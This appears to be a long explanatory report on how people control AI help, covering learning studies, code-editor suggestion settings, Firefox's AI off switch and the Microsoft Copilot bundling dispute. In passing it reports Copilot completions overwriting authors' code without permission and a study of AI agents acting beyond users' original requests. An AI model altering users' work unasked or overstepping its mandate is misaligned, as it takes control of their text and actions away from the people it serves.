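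The two kinds of help differed more in their effect on autonomy, meaning how well students said they could direct their own learning. Full control lowered autonomy by 0.27 standard deviations overall and by 0.38 in the bottom third, while shared control barely changed it. Perhaps having to say what they needed made weaker students realize how unsure they were. In interviews, five out of six students from the middle and bottom thirds said they had only glanced at the feedback or had read the extra problems without trying them.

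These findings are tentative. Only about half of the students with access used the system, and more than a quarter of the original 373 did not provide complete data. The help was also less tempting than the chess button, because it took a day to arrive and the hints did not give the final answer.

In an earlier experiment at the same school, students automatically received problems they had got wrong, along with AI hints. The bottom third improved by 0.67 standard deviations, while the top third reported managing their own learning less well than before. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend more compulsory support for weaker students and more freedom for stronger ones. But the result for the bottom third is based on comparing only 13 students who received the hints with 10 who received nothing.

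### Making people wait

Knowledge at Wharton suggests that designers could keep students working through difficulty by making them wait 30 seconds for a hint or by limiting requests per session. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a longer wait in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*.

In one experiment, 334 university students in Berlin studied an economics text for 25 minutes and then took a test without the text. One group had only the text while studying. A second group could also ask an AI tutor questions throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after the first ten minutes. The researchers expected the wait to help, because students would have to read before asking.

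Instead, students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without a tutor. Those who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The difference between the two tutor groups was less certain, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in 15. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that waiting helps, but it doesn't firmly establish that waiting does harm.

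Students with open access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes on average before asking their first question, and they asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think these students had saved up points of confusion that the others cleared up along the way.

A pause switch such as Nora's Snooze button also blocks help for a fixed time. Unlike the students, though, Nora decides when the pause begins and can end it early, so she might avoid the problem of saved-up questions.

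A program could also withhold help until the user has made an attempt, rather than block it for a fixed time. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about an incorrect solution. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI-written hint from the start, and some wrote their own hint first, then saw the AI's and revised theirs. About 45% of the hints written without AI identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% of those written with immediate help and 12.5% of those written with deferred help. These figures measure the quality of the hints, some of which were written with AI help, so they don't show which students learned the most.

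### When the help disappears

Liu and colleagues tested whether people try less hard after they lose access to an AI assistant. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fraction problems and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI throughout. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had each problem's solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

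| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped some weaker participants avoid exclusion. In the second experiment, which used an unaided pretest instead, the difference in problems solved was much smaller and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

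In the second experiment, 61% of participants with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have differed in other ways.

Some of the effect may come from missed practice, since the control group had worked through all the earlier problems alone. Glessmer also points out that participants earned the same however long they took, so they had good reason to finish quickly, especially after the assistant they had been encouraged to use suddenly disappeared. The control group was paid the same, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but irritation at losing the assistant might. The final problems also came straight after the others, and people might have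 persisted as usual if tested the next day.

### How far this carries over to writing

A chess player gains little from winning a training game by pressing a button, because the purpose of the game is to improve. Nora writes to her landlord to get the boiler repaired, so she may not mind if an assistant helps her and she learns nothing about writing letters. Not learning matters more to a student who faces an exam, or to anyone who will have to write without help or judge whether a draft is good.

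For people who want to learn, the evidence on writing is more encouraging than the chess result. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. Some then practiced rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that immediately produced an improved version, some practiced without the tool, and some did not practice.

The AI group put in less effort, typing about a quarter as much as those who practiced alone. Yet their letters on a test without AI were 0.38 standard deviations better, and the advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example improved as much as those who practiced with the tool, so Lira and colleagues think the tool may teach by example.

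That could explain the contrast with chess. A well-organized letter illustrates principles that apply to other letters, while the best move in one chess position may be useless in the next game. But this tool was unusually well suited to teaching, because the researchers had designed it to apply the five principles from the lesson, and they used the same principles to score the letters. Readers who knew nothing about the experiment also preferred the AI group's letters, though by a smaller margin, choosing them in 54% of comparisons, against 50% for letters by people who had practiced alone.

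In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without help. The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the second essay.

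Most students who used AI asked it mainly to explain ideas. About 9% had it do the writing. They submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. Only a few students were in this group, and they had chosen to work this way. The second essay also tested how well students knew the topic, so the overall gain doesn't show that AI made them better writers in general.

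Results for professionals are more mixed. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a trial that gave some lawyers an AI drafting tool for their daily work. After three months, those lawyers scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without the tool, according to the newsletter The Signal. The benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, while junior ones produced both more good work and more poor work. Experience may therefore protect people when they write, although it didn't protect the chess players.

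The stage at which people use AI may matter too. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with about 100 law students, in which those who used AI while working out the legal rules did better at a later stage of the task. But some of the stronger writers did worse when they used it to revise, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

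None of these writing experiments compared automatic suggestions with help on request. They show that having help available doesn't necessarily weaken people's writing, and that the effect may depend on whether people use the help to understand something or to avoid the work.

### Who should set the limits

The chess researchers advise designers to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control" and to let an algorithm decide when help is good for learning. This might protect people's skills, but it would take away their choice of when to get help. An adult can reasonably care more about finishing a letter than about improving as a writer, and a program can't determine from her typing alone which she wants that day.

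Designers can also be wrong about what is good for users. Fischer and colleagues expected their ten-minute wait to help, but if they had built it into a product without testing it, students might have learned less. Still, the players who preferred "no tips" show that people don't always want every form of help to be available.

Limiting help may have benefits besides learning. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), eight students could use a chatbot without limit while writing an essay, and eight others had only three prompts. Five of the students with three prompts said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of those with unlimited use. But the groups were tiny, and the limited chatbot also gave shorter, more general advice, so the number of prompts may not have caused the difference.

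In that study the researchers set the limit. People can also set their own before they are tempted. HCI researchers use the term "commitment interface" for a tool that holds people to such a decision. Nora could set her text editor to offer no suggestions until she has written a full draft, and to ignore any change to this rule until the next day.

Choosing how strict to make limits is difficult. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) explain in *SwitchTube* that people easily ignore weak limits, such as a screen-time warning with an "Ignore Limit" button, while strict ones can frustrate them so much that they abandon the tool. In earlier research on a similar system, people tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually move to easier ones.

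Lukoff and colleagues tested a flexible version on YouTube, which involves no AI writing but offers a similar temptation. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their viewing habits used an app with a different design each week. One design opened with recommendations, another opened with a search box, and the third let people switch between the two. The version with the switch gave people a greater sense of agency, satisfied them more and fitted their goals better. The control was therefore still useful even though people could give in at any moment. But watching too many videos differs from having a program write a paragraph, and the study didn't measure skill.

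*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which learners on an online platform had to book times to study and could begin only during those times. They kept about 87% of their ordinary bookings. However, they made a similar share of bookings on the day of the session, so most commitments lasted only a few hours. The researchers call the scheme "deliberately paternalistic" because learners chose their times but not whether to be restricted to them. They don't know how it would affect motivation beyond the 25 days of the study.

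A rule set in advance is also of little use if it leaves the decision for later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports on people who wrote standing rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. For most rules they chose "ask", so the agent came back for approval, and they then approved many actions that went beyond their original request. If Nora's rule is "ask me before suggesting anything", she will still have to make the decision while stuck and tired, which she wanted to avoid.

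Even a firm limit helps only if the person chooses it well. The students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment thought, on average, that people should read for 15 to 17 minutes before turning to the tutor. If they could have set their own lock, many would probably have chosen a longer wait than the ten minutes that seemed not to help them. Setting limits in advance can protect people from temptation, but they also need a way to check whether the limit is working, such as writing something without help every few weeks and comparing it with their earlier work.

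## Usage data from code editors that let users pause or tune suggestions

Programmers have more controls over AI suggestions than most other writers do, and the makers of code editors publish usage figures from large numbers of people doing ordinary work. But most of these figures are counts of accepted suggestions, which are weak evidence of whether users are in charge.

### Controls that followed complaints

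By default, Visual Studio requests a completion from Copilot at every keystroke. Programmers told Microsoft the completions were too intrusive. Thurrott's *Microsoft Scales Back the GitHub Copilot Interruptions in Visual Studio* describes a more serious problem. When Copilot's code roughly matched what the author was typing, it sometimes completed the code and overwrote the author's own. Unless the author had pressed Tab by accident, Copilot was changing the text without permission as well as being distracting.

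Microsoft's *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (August 2025) describes several new options. Programmers can make the editor wait for a pause in typing, so that suggestions don't flash up and vanish while they type quickly. They can also turn off automatic completions and request them with a shortcut. A small bar then shows that Copilot is working, and it disappears after a few seconds if there is nothing to suggest.

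Another option applies to next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code based on the programmer's latest edits. If someone renames a variable, for example, Copilot can suggest the new name wherever the old one appears. The option collapses each suggestion to a mark in the margin. The programmer clicks the mark or presses Tab to see the change, then presses Tab to accept it. After that, related suggestions open automatically, but unrelated ones stay collapsed.

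Programmers can also accept a completion one word or one line at a time. In 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft company that makes Copilot, added a way to click on a point in the suggestion and accept everything before it (GitHub, 2026). One commenter on Microsoft's announcement called autocompletion "a blessing AND a curse" and said they had been getting whole blocks of code when they wanted only a small part.

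These options solve different problems. Waiting for a pause changes only the timing. A margin mark also appears without a request, but the programmer decides when to read the suggestion, much as writers did with the dot in Yoshida and colleagues' story editor. Accepting by the word gives programmers finer control over what enters the file but doesn't reduce interruptions.

VS Code has similar options besides its Snooze button, but users have to find them. According to VS Code's *AI settings reference*, next edit suggestions are on by default, the option to collapse them is off, and inline suggestions appear with no added delay. Copilot's inline suggestions are on by default for code but off in plain text, in Markdown (a simple format for documents) and in the box where programmers describe their changes. People who write prose in VS Code therefore get inline suggestions only if they turn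 them on.

More controls can also confuse users. In *Help me get inline suggest usable*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user wanted suggestions only at some moments. Turning them off would have removed the useful ones too, and the user found the "morass of settings" overwhelming. In *No way to make Tab autocomplete less aggressive/distracting*, on the same forum, a user asked for a delay and a small dot that would show when a suggestion was ready. Visual Studio has options close to both the delay and the dot.

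A control can also fail. One Cursor user reported in *Cursor Tab Snooze does not suppress inline suggestions (Disable globally works)* that suggestions kept appearing after they clicked Snooze, although turning suggestions off globally worked. A single report doesn't show how common the fault was.

### Letting users set the eagerness

Companies that tried to find the right amount of help for everyone found that users disagreed. In *Windsurf Tab v2*, Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, reports that some users it interviewed called a model "too aggressive" and others called the same model "not bold enough". GitHub and the VS Code team heard similar complaints from both sides about next edit suggestions. People who send feedback may have stronger opinions than other users, but their disagreement is still a good argument for a setting, because any single default would annoy some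 of them.

Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, describe how VS Code lets users choose low, medium or high eagerness. They define eagerness by how often suggestions appear and how large each one is. The same model produces all three behaviors. The program adds a short tag to the model's input for low or high eagerness and adds nothing for medium.

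To teach the model what the tags mean, the team collected several good responses to each training prompt and ranked them by edit distance, the number of characters a suggestion would change. They used responses that changed little as examples of low eagerness and those that changed a lot as examples of high eagerness. A response with no suggestion changes nothing, so the ranking reflects how often suggestions are made as well as how large they are.

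Combining frequency and size in one setting is a drawback for programmers who want frequent but small suggestions, or rare but large ones. In Microsoft's demonstration, which used the same starting line of code for both settings, low eagerness led to five small suggestions and high eagerness to three larger ones. The low setting let the programmer decide on each piece separately but produced more suggestions to deal with, so it suits someone who wants close control over the code better than someone who wants fewer interruptions.

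Steenhoek and Abdullaev also say that the settings guide the model's behavior but don't strictly limit it. A programmer who needs suggestions to stop is therefore better off using Snooze or the off switch than low eagerness.

Windsurf's "aggression" setting seems mainly to control how much code the model predicts at once. Cognition decided to keep the frequency of predictions roughly constant and train its model to predict more code each time. It took the name from users, who called a model aggressive when it tried too hard to tidy up their work. For example, when a programmer has typed only the first word of a new function, the file briefly can't run, and a model trained to produce working code may try to repair it before the programmer has finished.

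Cognition says its new model predicts 54% more characters per suggestion on average, with no change in the acceptance rate. It doesn't say how many people have changed the aggression setting or whether they felt more in control afterward.

### Teaching the program to stay silent

A company can also try to reduce unwanted suggestions without asking users to set anything. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used records of about 168,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers to estimate, in two stages, the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion. The first model used the code and the programmer's recent activity, so the system could sometimes skip generating a suggestion at all. If the result was still unclear, a second model also used the suggestion itself.

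Mozannar and colleagues tested the method for hiding suggestions on records of past sessions. The records showed which of the suggestions it would have hidden had been rejected by programmers, but not whether the programmers would have worked better or felt more in control without them. The researchers also warned that rewarding a system only for accepted suggestions would encourage it to offer tiny fragments of code.

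Copilot already had a simpler filter in 2022, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues assume the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion, but GitHub had not said so.

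For Cursor, they wanted the model itself to learn when to make no suggestion, instead of adding a filter afterward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 points for one the user rejects, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

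0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best when it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This threshold follows from Horvitz's reasoning when an accepted suggestion gains 0.75 points and a rejected one loses 0.25. On average, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gains 0.15 points, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

These rewards count the benefit of a useful suggestion as three times the harm of a useless one. A programmer who has trouble regaining concentration might consider the two equal, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor chooses the ratio in advance, and the user has no say in it. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions that may follow it.

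Cursor's suggestion system receives more than 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version of the model and collect data on how people respond to it in one and a half to two hours. Users therefore train the model whenever they accept or reject a suggestion.

### What the published percentages add up to

Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both percentages are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

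0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new one would show 79, and users would accept 32% of them, again about 25. They would reject about 54 instead of 75. The new model could have produced roughly this result just by withholding a fifth of the suggestions, all of which users would have rejected. It could also have withheld some useful suggestions and improved others.

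The calculation would be wrong if Cursor meant that the acceptance rate rose by 28 percentage points. In the same example, the rate would then rise from 25% to 53%, and users would accept about 42 suggestions. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, or how they compared the two models.

GitHub gives more detail about next edit suggestions. It ran A/B tests of three new models in 2025, comparing each with the model then in use. The last column below multiplies the changes in the shown and acceptance rates, again on the assumption that they are relative:

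| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

GitHub made the May model offer suggestions less often because developers had complained about getting too many. Like Cursor's model, it seems to have cut many unwanted suggestions without removing any that people would have accepted. The November model showed a quarter fewer suggestions, and people probably accepted slightly fewer too. GitHub released it anyway, so the company was not simply trying to get as much of its code accepted as possible.

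The April figures show that an editor can annoy people less without reducing eagerness. Developers saw more suggestions but hid them at a lower rate, presumably because the suggestions were better.

A later change to Copilot also suggests that people don't always prefer the least intrusive display. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026) reported that user satisfaction improved after one model replaced two, even though a smaller share of suggestions appeared as gray text, which is less intrusive than other formats.

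The technical report on the same model, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), is more cautious. Users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, but this result was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The amount of suggested code that people accepted and kept did not reliably change.

In all these tests, the company decided how often suggestions appeared by changing the model. The results suggest that a program can be just as useful when it makes fewer suggestions, but they don't show what happens when users set the frequency themselves.

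### Why acceptance does not measure agency

Cognition and GitHub both acknowledge that a program can raise its acceptance rate without becoming more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore also reports how many characters users accept and keep. With a new model, this number rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Counting retained code measures usefulness better, but it doesn't measure agency, since a programmer may keep code she never read as well as code she checked carefully. Cognition prefers to count how much code its program helps people write, and wants to save them as many keystrokes as possible. By that measure, a program that writes everything would be ideal, regardless of its effect on the programmer's skill or sense of ownership.

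None of the three kinds of agency corresponds to a particular acceptance rate. If a suggestion enters the file only when the programmer presses Tab, she has the same authority over the text whether she accepts one suggestion in ten or nine in ten. Felt control may differ. People in the gratitude experiment who accepted more suggestions reported less of it, but that was only a correlation. A low rate doesn't guarantee independence either. Writers in Agarwal and colleagues' study rejected most suggestions but still took about half of their text from the model.

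In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether people think about the code they accept. They built a tool called Clover, which automatically suggests one line of code when the user pauses. Fifty-five students in a first-year programming course had an hour to solve a standard problem with it. The students didn't know that some suggestions were deliberately wrong for what they were doing. A student writing a counter might see a line that subtracted one instead of adding one. Accepting such a line meant failing what the researchers call an attention check.

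The more often students accepted suggestions with Tab, the more of these checks they tended to fail (rank correlation 0.73). High acceptance can therefore be a warning sign. But part of the correlation is built into the measure, because failing a check means accepting a suggestion. A student who ignored every suggestion without reading any would pass all the checks.

Comparing how often each student accepted good and bad suggestions would be more informative. A student who accepts half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones is probably paying attention, while one who accepts half of each probably isn't. If bad suggestions are rare, these two students will have almost the same overall acceptance rate.

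Hutchison and colleagues also measured how long each suggestion stayed on screen before the student acted. Students who took longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26), and with 55 students, one at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in 18. A long delay is also ambiguous, since the student could be studying the suggestion or thinking about something else.

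Attention also did not reliably lead to better programs. Failing attention checks had a correlation of only −0.17 with passing the finished program's tests. Some students may have accepted wrong lines and then found the mistakes by running their code. They would have solved the problem, but one could not tell from a log of accepted suggestions how much of the solution they understood.

The acceptance rate depends on what a researcher counts. On average, students left about 18 suggestions unchanged after accepting them or typing them out. They accepted another 18 and immediately edited them, deleted fewer than one and ignored 36. Counting only the suggestions they left unchanged gives an acceptance rate of about 25%, while counting every press of the Tab key gives just under 50%. Students varied widely, and a few accepted far more suggestions than the rest.

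People can accept suggestions without paying attention to them, which matters for systems that learn from users. GitHub says it is exploring next edit suggestions that become more or less assertive depending on how often a person accepts, dismisses or ignores them. This would save people from searching through settings, and the Cursor user who asked for a dot also wanted the program to learn from repeated refusals. But if a tired programmer accepts everything, such a system could respond by showing her more suggestions, while an eagerness setting would stay the same until she changed it.

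### Nobody seems to have tested the pause switch

No published experiment seems to have compared programmers who have a snooze button with programmers who don't. The nearest result comes from the technical report on Copilot's new model. With the same model, people dismissed 22% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing them ones they had already ignored. This suggests an editor can become less annoying without a better model. But some of the drop is automatic, because nobody can dismiss a suggestion that isn't shown again. The editor also decided what to hide, whereas a user who clicks Snooze makes that decision herself.

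Companies could learn how well pausing works for people from logs that their editors could easily keep. If people often click Microsoft's Snooze button eight or ten times in a row, that would suggest they want pauses much longer than five minutes. If many people cancel after a minute, five minutes is too long for them. If they often turn suggestions off completely soon after a pause ends, the automatic return is probably a nuisance.

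Logs alone wouldn't show whether the pause button gives people more control, because those who use it are probably already more annoyed by suggestions. Researchers would have to assign the button at random, then ask both groups how much control they felt and test how well they understood the code they had just written. A third group could have equally long pauses at times chosen by the program. If people with the button did better than this group, the benefit would come from choosing when to pause and not just from the pauses themselves.

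## Off switches in consumer products, and what people say they want

Programmers can snooze suggestions or request them one at a time. People who use a browser, a design app or office software usually get a simpler control, a switch that turns AI features off. The best-documented example is in Firefox, because the browser's maker, Mozilla, has disclosed how many people use the switch.

### Firefox's "kill switch"

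Anthony Enzor-DeMeo had been telling interviewers that AI would come to Firefox by the time he became Mozilla's chief executive in December 2025. Many users objected. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* reports that one had returned to Firefox "BECAUSE it was the last AI-free browser" and another warned that AI would drive people to other browsers. Enzor-DeMeo promised on Reddit that "a real kill switch" would arrive in early 2026. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* also quotes Jake Archibald, a Mozilla employee, as saying that every AI feature would be opt-in.

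Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* describes a settings panel, added to the desktop browser in February 2026, that covers five features: translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users can manage each feature separately or turn on "Block AI enhancements", which blocks them all and stops pop-ups that advertise them. This setting also blocks AI features that Mozilla adds later, and it stays on after updates.

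In the following months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. Enzor-DeMeo, who reported these figures in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), wrote that "almost nobody used" the switch. People were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI, which produces new content, and most found translation useful.

Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 2 million people blocked everything and 6 million blocked something. The true numbers may be lower, because the panel launched only on desktop.

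### Why so few people used it

The Next Web concludes that people "wanted the option" but "did not want to use it". That treats the people who complained and the people Mozilla counted as one group. Two million is surely far more than the number who complained in public, so everyone who complained could have used the switch without raising the figure above 1%. Others may have left Firefox, as some threatened to, and so were no longer counted. Firefox also lets people stop sending usage data to Mozilla. Those who do are probably more eager than average to block AI, and Mozilla would have missed them if it relied on that data.

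The article also reports that the remaining users "left everything on", but much of Firefox's AI does nothing until someone asks for it. Firefox head Ajit Varma said that only 5% of users had tried the chatbot sidebar, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*. The great majority therefore neither used the sidebar nor blocked it, and they had little reason to turn off something they never opened. Gmail's suggestions, by contrast, appear in the middle of a sentence, so the Firefox figure is weak evidence of how many people would want to switch off suggestions in their writing.

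Even within Firefox, the low figure has at least three possible explanations. Most people may be content with the AI features or not bothered by them. They may dislike the features but never open the settings, or not know the panel exists. Or they may value being able to turn AI off even though they don't do it.

If users were content, that would be good news for Mozilla, but it wouldn't show that they remain independent of AI's influence. Most users of the slanted writing assistants didn't notice the bias, so they would have had no reason to look for an off switch.

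Enzor-DeMeo prefers the last explanation and writes that having a way out "is the most important thing". The usage figure alone can't support this, because he could also have cited heavy use of the switch as proof of its importance. The idea is still reasonable, since someone who doesn't mind translation today may be glad that she can block whatever Mozilla adds next year. A Firefox user could be better off for having a switch she never uses, just as Fudenberg and Levine's researcher was worse off for having a temptation she never gave in to. The experiments with settings for social media feeds also lend this idea some support.

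#### Data that would separate the explanations

Mozilla could start by counting how many people open the panel. If 40 of every 1,000 users turn something off and only 50 open the panel, then four out of five people who saw the choice used it, and many of the others may not know about it. If 800 open it, only one in 20 of them turned anything off, which would suggest that most were content. However, people who go looking for the panel probably already want to turn something off, so Mozilla would learn more by showing it to a random group.

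Mozilla could also vary the default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing. Half of new users would get a browser with the AI features allowed, and half would get one with them blocked. Suppose that 4% of the first group blocked something and 10% of the second group unblocked something. Assuming that nobody rejects a setting just because it is the default, the remaining 86% would keep whichever setting they were given. Most of the 96% who leave the features on today would then be following the default, and if the features had been blocked by default, Mozilla could have reported that 90% of people leave them off.

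Such people might not know about the setting, or might not care about it. A third group could see a screen at the start that offers "allow", "block" and "decide later", with nothing preselected. If many of them chose "block", the usual default would be hiding a real preference. If nearly all chose "decide later", most people probably don't care much.

Mozilla could test whether an off switch has value to people who don't use it by telling a random half of new users about the switch, then later asking both halves how much they trust Firefox and how much control they feel they have. If only about 4% of the informed half used the switch, a large difference between the halves could hardly come from those users alone.

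### What happens when people have to choose

Mozilla has some evidence about defaults from how people choose browsers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires phones to show a screen where people pick a browser, instead of starting with Apple's or Google's. Mozilla reported more than six million new installations through this screen, and people who chose Firefox there were five times as likely as others to stick with it, according to Fast Company Middle East. Varma believes that people otherwise keep the browser they start with because it is "just good enough" and they never have a reason to question it.

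The six million installations suggest that many people will leave a default when asked to choose. The comparison of who stayed is less informative, because people who picked Firefox from a list may already have preferred it. The screen has also not made Firefox popular on phones, where its share of browsing in Germany is 1.59%, compared with 19.4% on desktop computers. Many people still prefer the default when they are asked to choose.

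People also understand what it means to choose a browser. A screen asking whether to allow "AI enhancements" would be harder to answer, since users would first have to know what the phrase includes.

### What the maker counts as AI

In November 2026, the design app Canva introduced its own switch, which turns off "most" generative AI (Washenko, 2026, *Canva Will Let Users Switch Off Most Generative AI*). The new settings can hide AI design tools and reduce the number of AI-generated images that users see in Canva's library, though not with complete accuracy (Collins, 2026, *'The choice should always be yours'*).

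Hiding Canva's AI tools is easier than filtering AI images out of its library. Canva knows which tools it built, so it can hide them reliably, but to filter the library it has to know which images a model made. Suppose a search finds 100 pictures, 30 of them AI-generated. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly hides 5% of the rest would leave 3 AI pictures among about 70 results and remove three or four that people had made. An off switch for writing has a similar limit. Nora can stop her email program from composing sentences for her, but her landlord may still use a model to write his or her reply.

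In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a different kind of switch in Canary, an early test version of its Edge browser. The switch disables on-device AI features, which run on the user's own computer instead of a company's servers. Vivek (2026) points out in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* that it was unclear which of these features the switch disables.

That boundary suits some objections better than others. A person who is short of disk space may want to turn off on-device AI, since the models can be large. The Next Web mentions Enzor-DeMeo's complaint that Google had silently downloaded a 4-gigabyte model onto people's machines. A person who worries about privacy might prefer to turn off cloud AI instead, because on-device features needn't send her text anywhere. A writer who finds suggestions distracting doesn't care whether they come from her own device or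 a remote server.

| Switch | What it covers | What a user may still encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | The browser's AI features, including translation and later additions | AI on the websites she visits |
| Canva | Most generative AI tools, and many AI images in the library | The remaining tools, and images the filter misses |
| Edge (test version) | Some or all features that run on her computer | Features that run on Microsoft's servers |

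Firefox's switch looks the most complete, but it too depends on a debatable definition. Mozilla says the panel blocks "generative AI features", yet its list of features includes translation. Enzor-DeMeo treats translation as machine learning, the older and broader field that includes generative AI, and suspects that many people object mainly to machines that create new content. But a model also creates new text when it translates a page. He acknowledges that AI "has no agreed-upon definition".

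The definition may also affect the usage figures. Someone who dislikes chatbots but reads foreign news would lose translation by blocking everything, so she has a good reason to turn off only the chatbot. This may partly explain why three times as many people blocked specific features as blocked them all. If Mozilla had left translation out of the complete block, more people might have used the block, even with the same opinions of AI.

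An off switch would be more useful to writers if it were based on what each feature does to a draft rather than on the technology behind it. Spelling correction, suggested sentences and automatic summaries may all use similar models, but a writer might want to block anything that adds words to her email and keep whatever only marks mistakes. A switch based on that distinction would let her keep control of the text without having to know which features count as AI.

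### A choice that customers had to find

People also can't use a choice they don't know about. Microsoft added an AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, its package of Word, Excel and other office software. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Microsoft over how it had told customers about Copilot.

According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft raised the yearly price of its Personal plan from 109 to 159 Australian dollars, and its Family plan from 139 to 179, when it added Copilot. It sent two emails and published a blog post to tell subscribers with automatic renewal about the changes. The regulator alleges that these messages gave about 2.7 million customers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

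Microsoft offered a third option, a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price and no Copilot. Subscribers saw it only after they opened their account page, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the expensive one. The ACCC learned of the plan partly from customers who found it while canceling.

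Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologized to customers and offered refunds, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. It admitted that its plans and pricing had been unclear. Customers could do nothing and keep Copilot, or switch to Classic and get money back, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* explains.

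Microsoft is still contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, summarizes the defense Microsoft has filed. Microsoft accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic. But it argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, so Copilot was an ordinary improvement and not a separate product that needed their consent. It describes Classic as a temporary "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and says the emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions. A support article and another blog post had mentioned Classic in January 2025.

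Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain, because Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary customer. If an email appears to set out someone's choices but leaves out a cheaper one, a later article elsewhere may not correct that impression. The court had not ruled when the firm published its analysis on July 20, 2026.

A week later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation. It is examining whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options before renewal, and has made no finding, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). In Britain, too, subscribers moved to the more expensive plan automatically unless they chose otherwise, paying an extra £25 a year, according to Bristows' *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency*.

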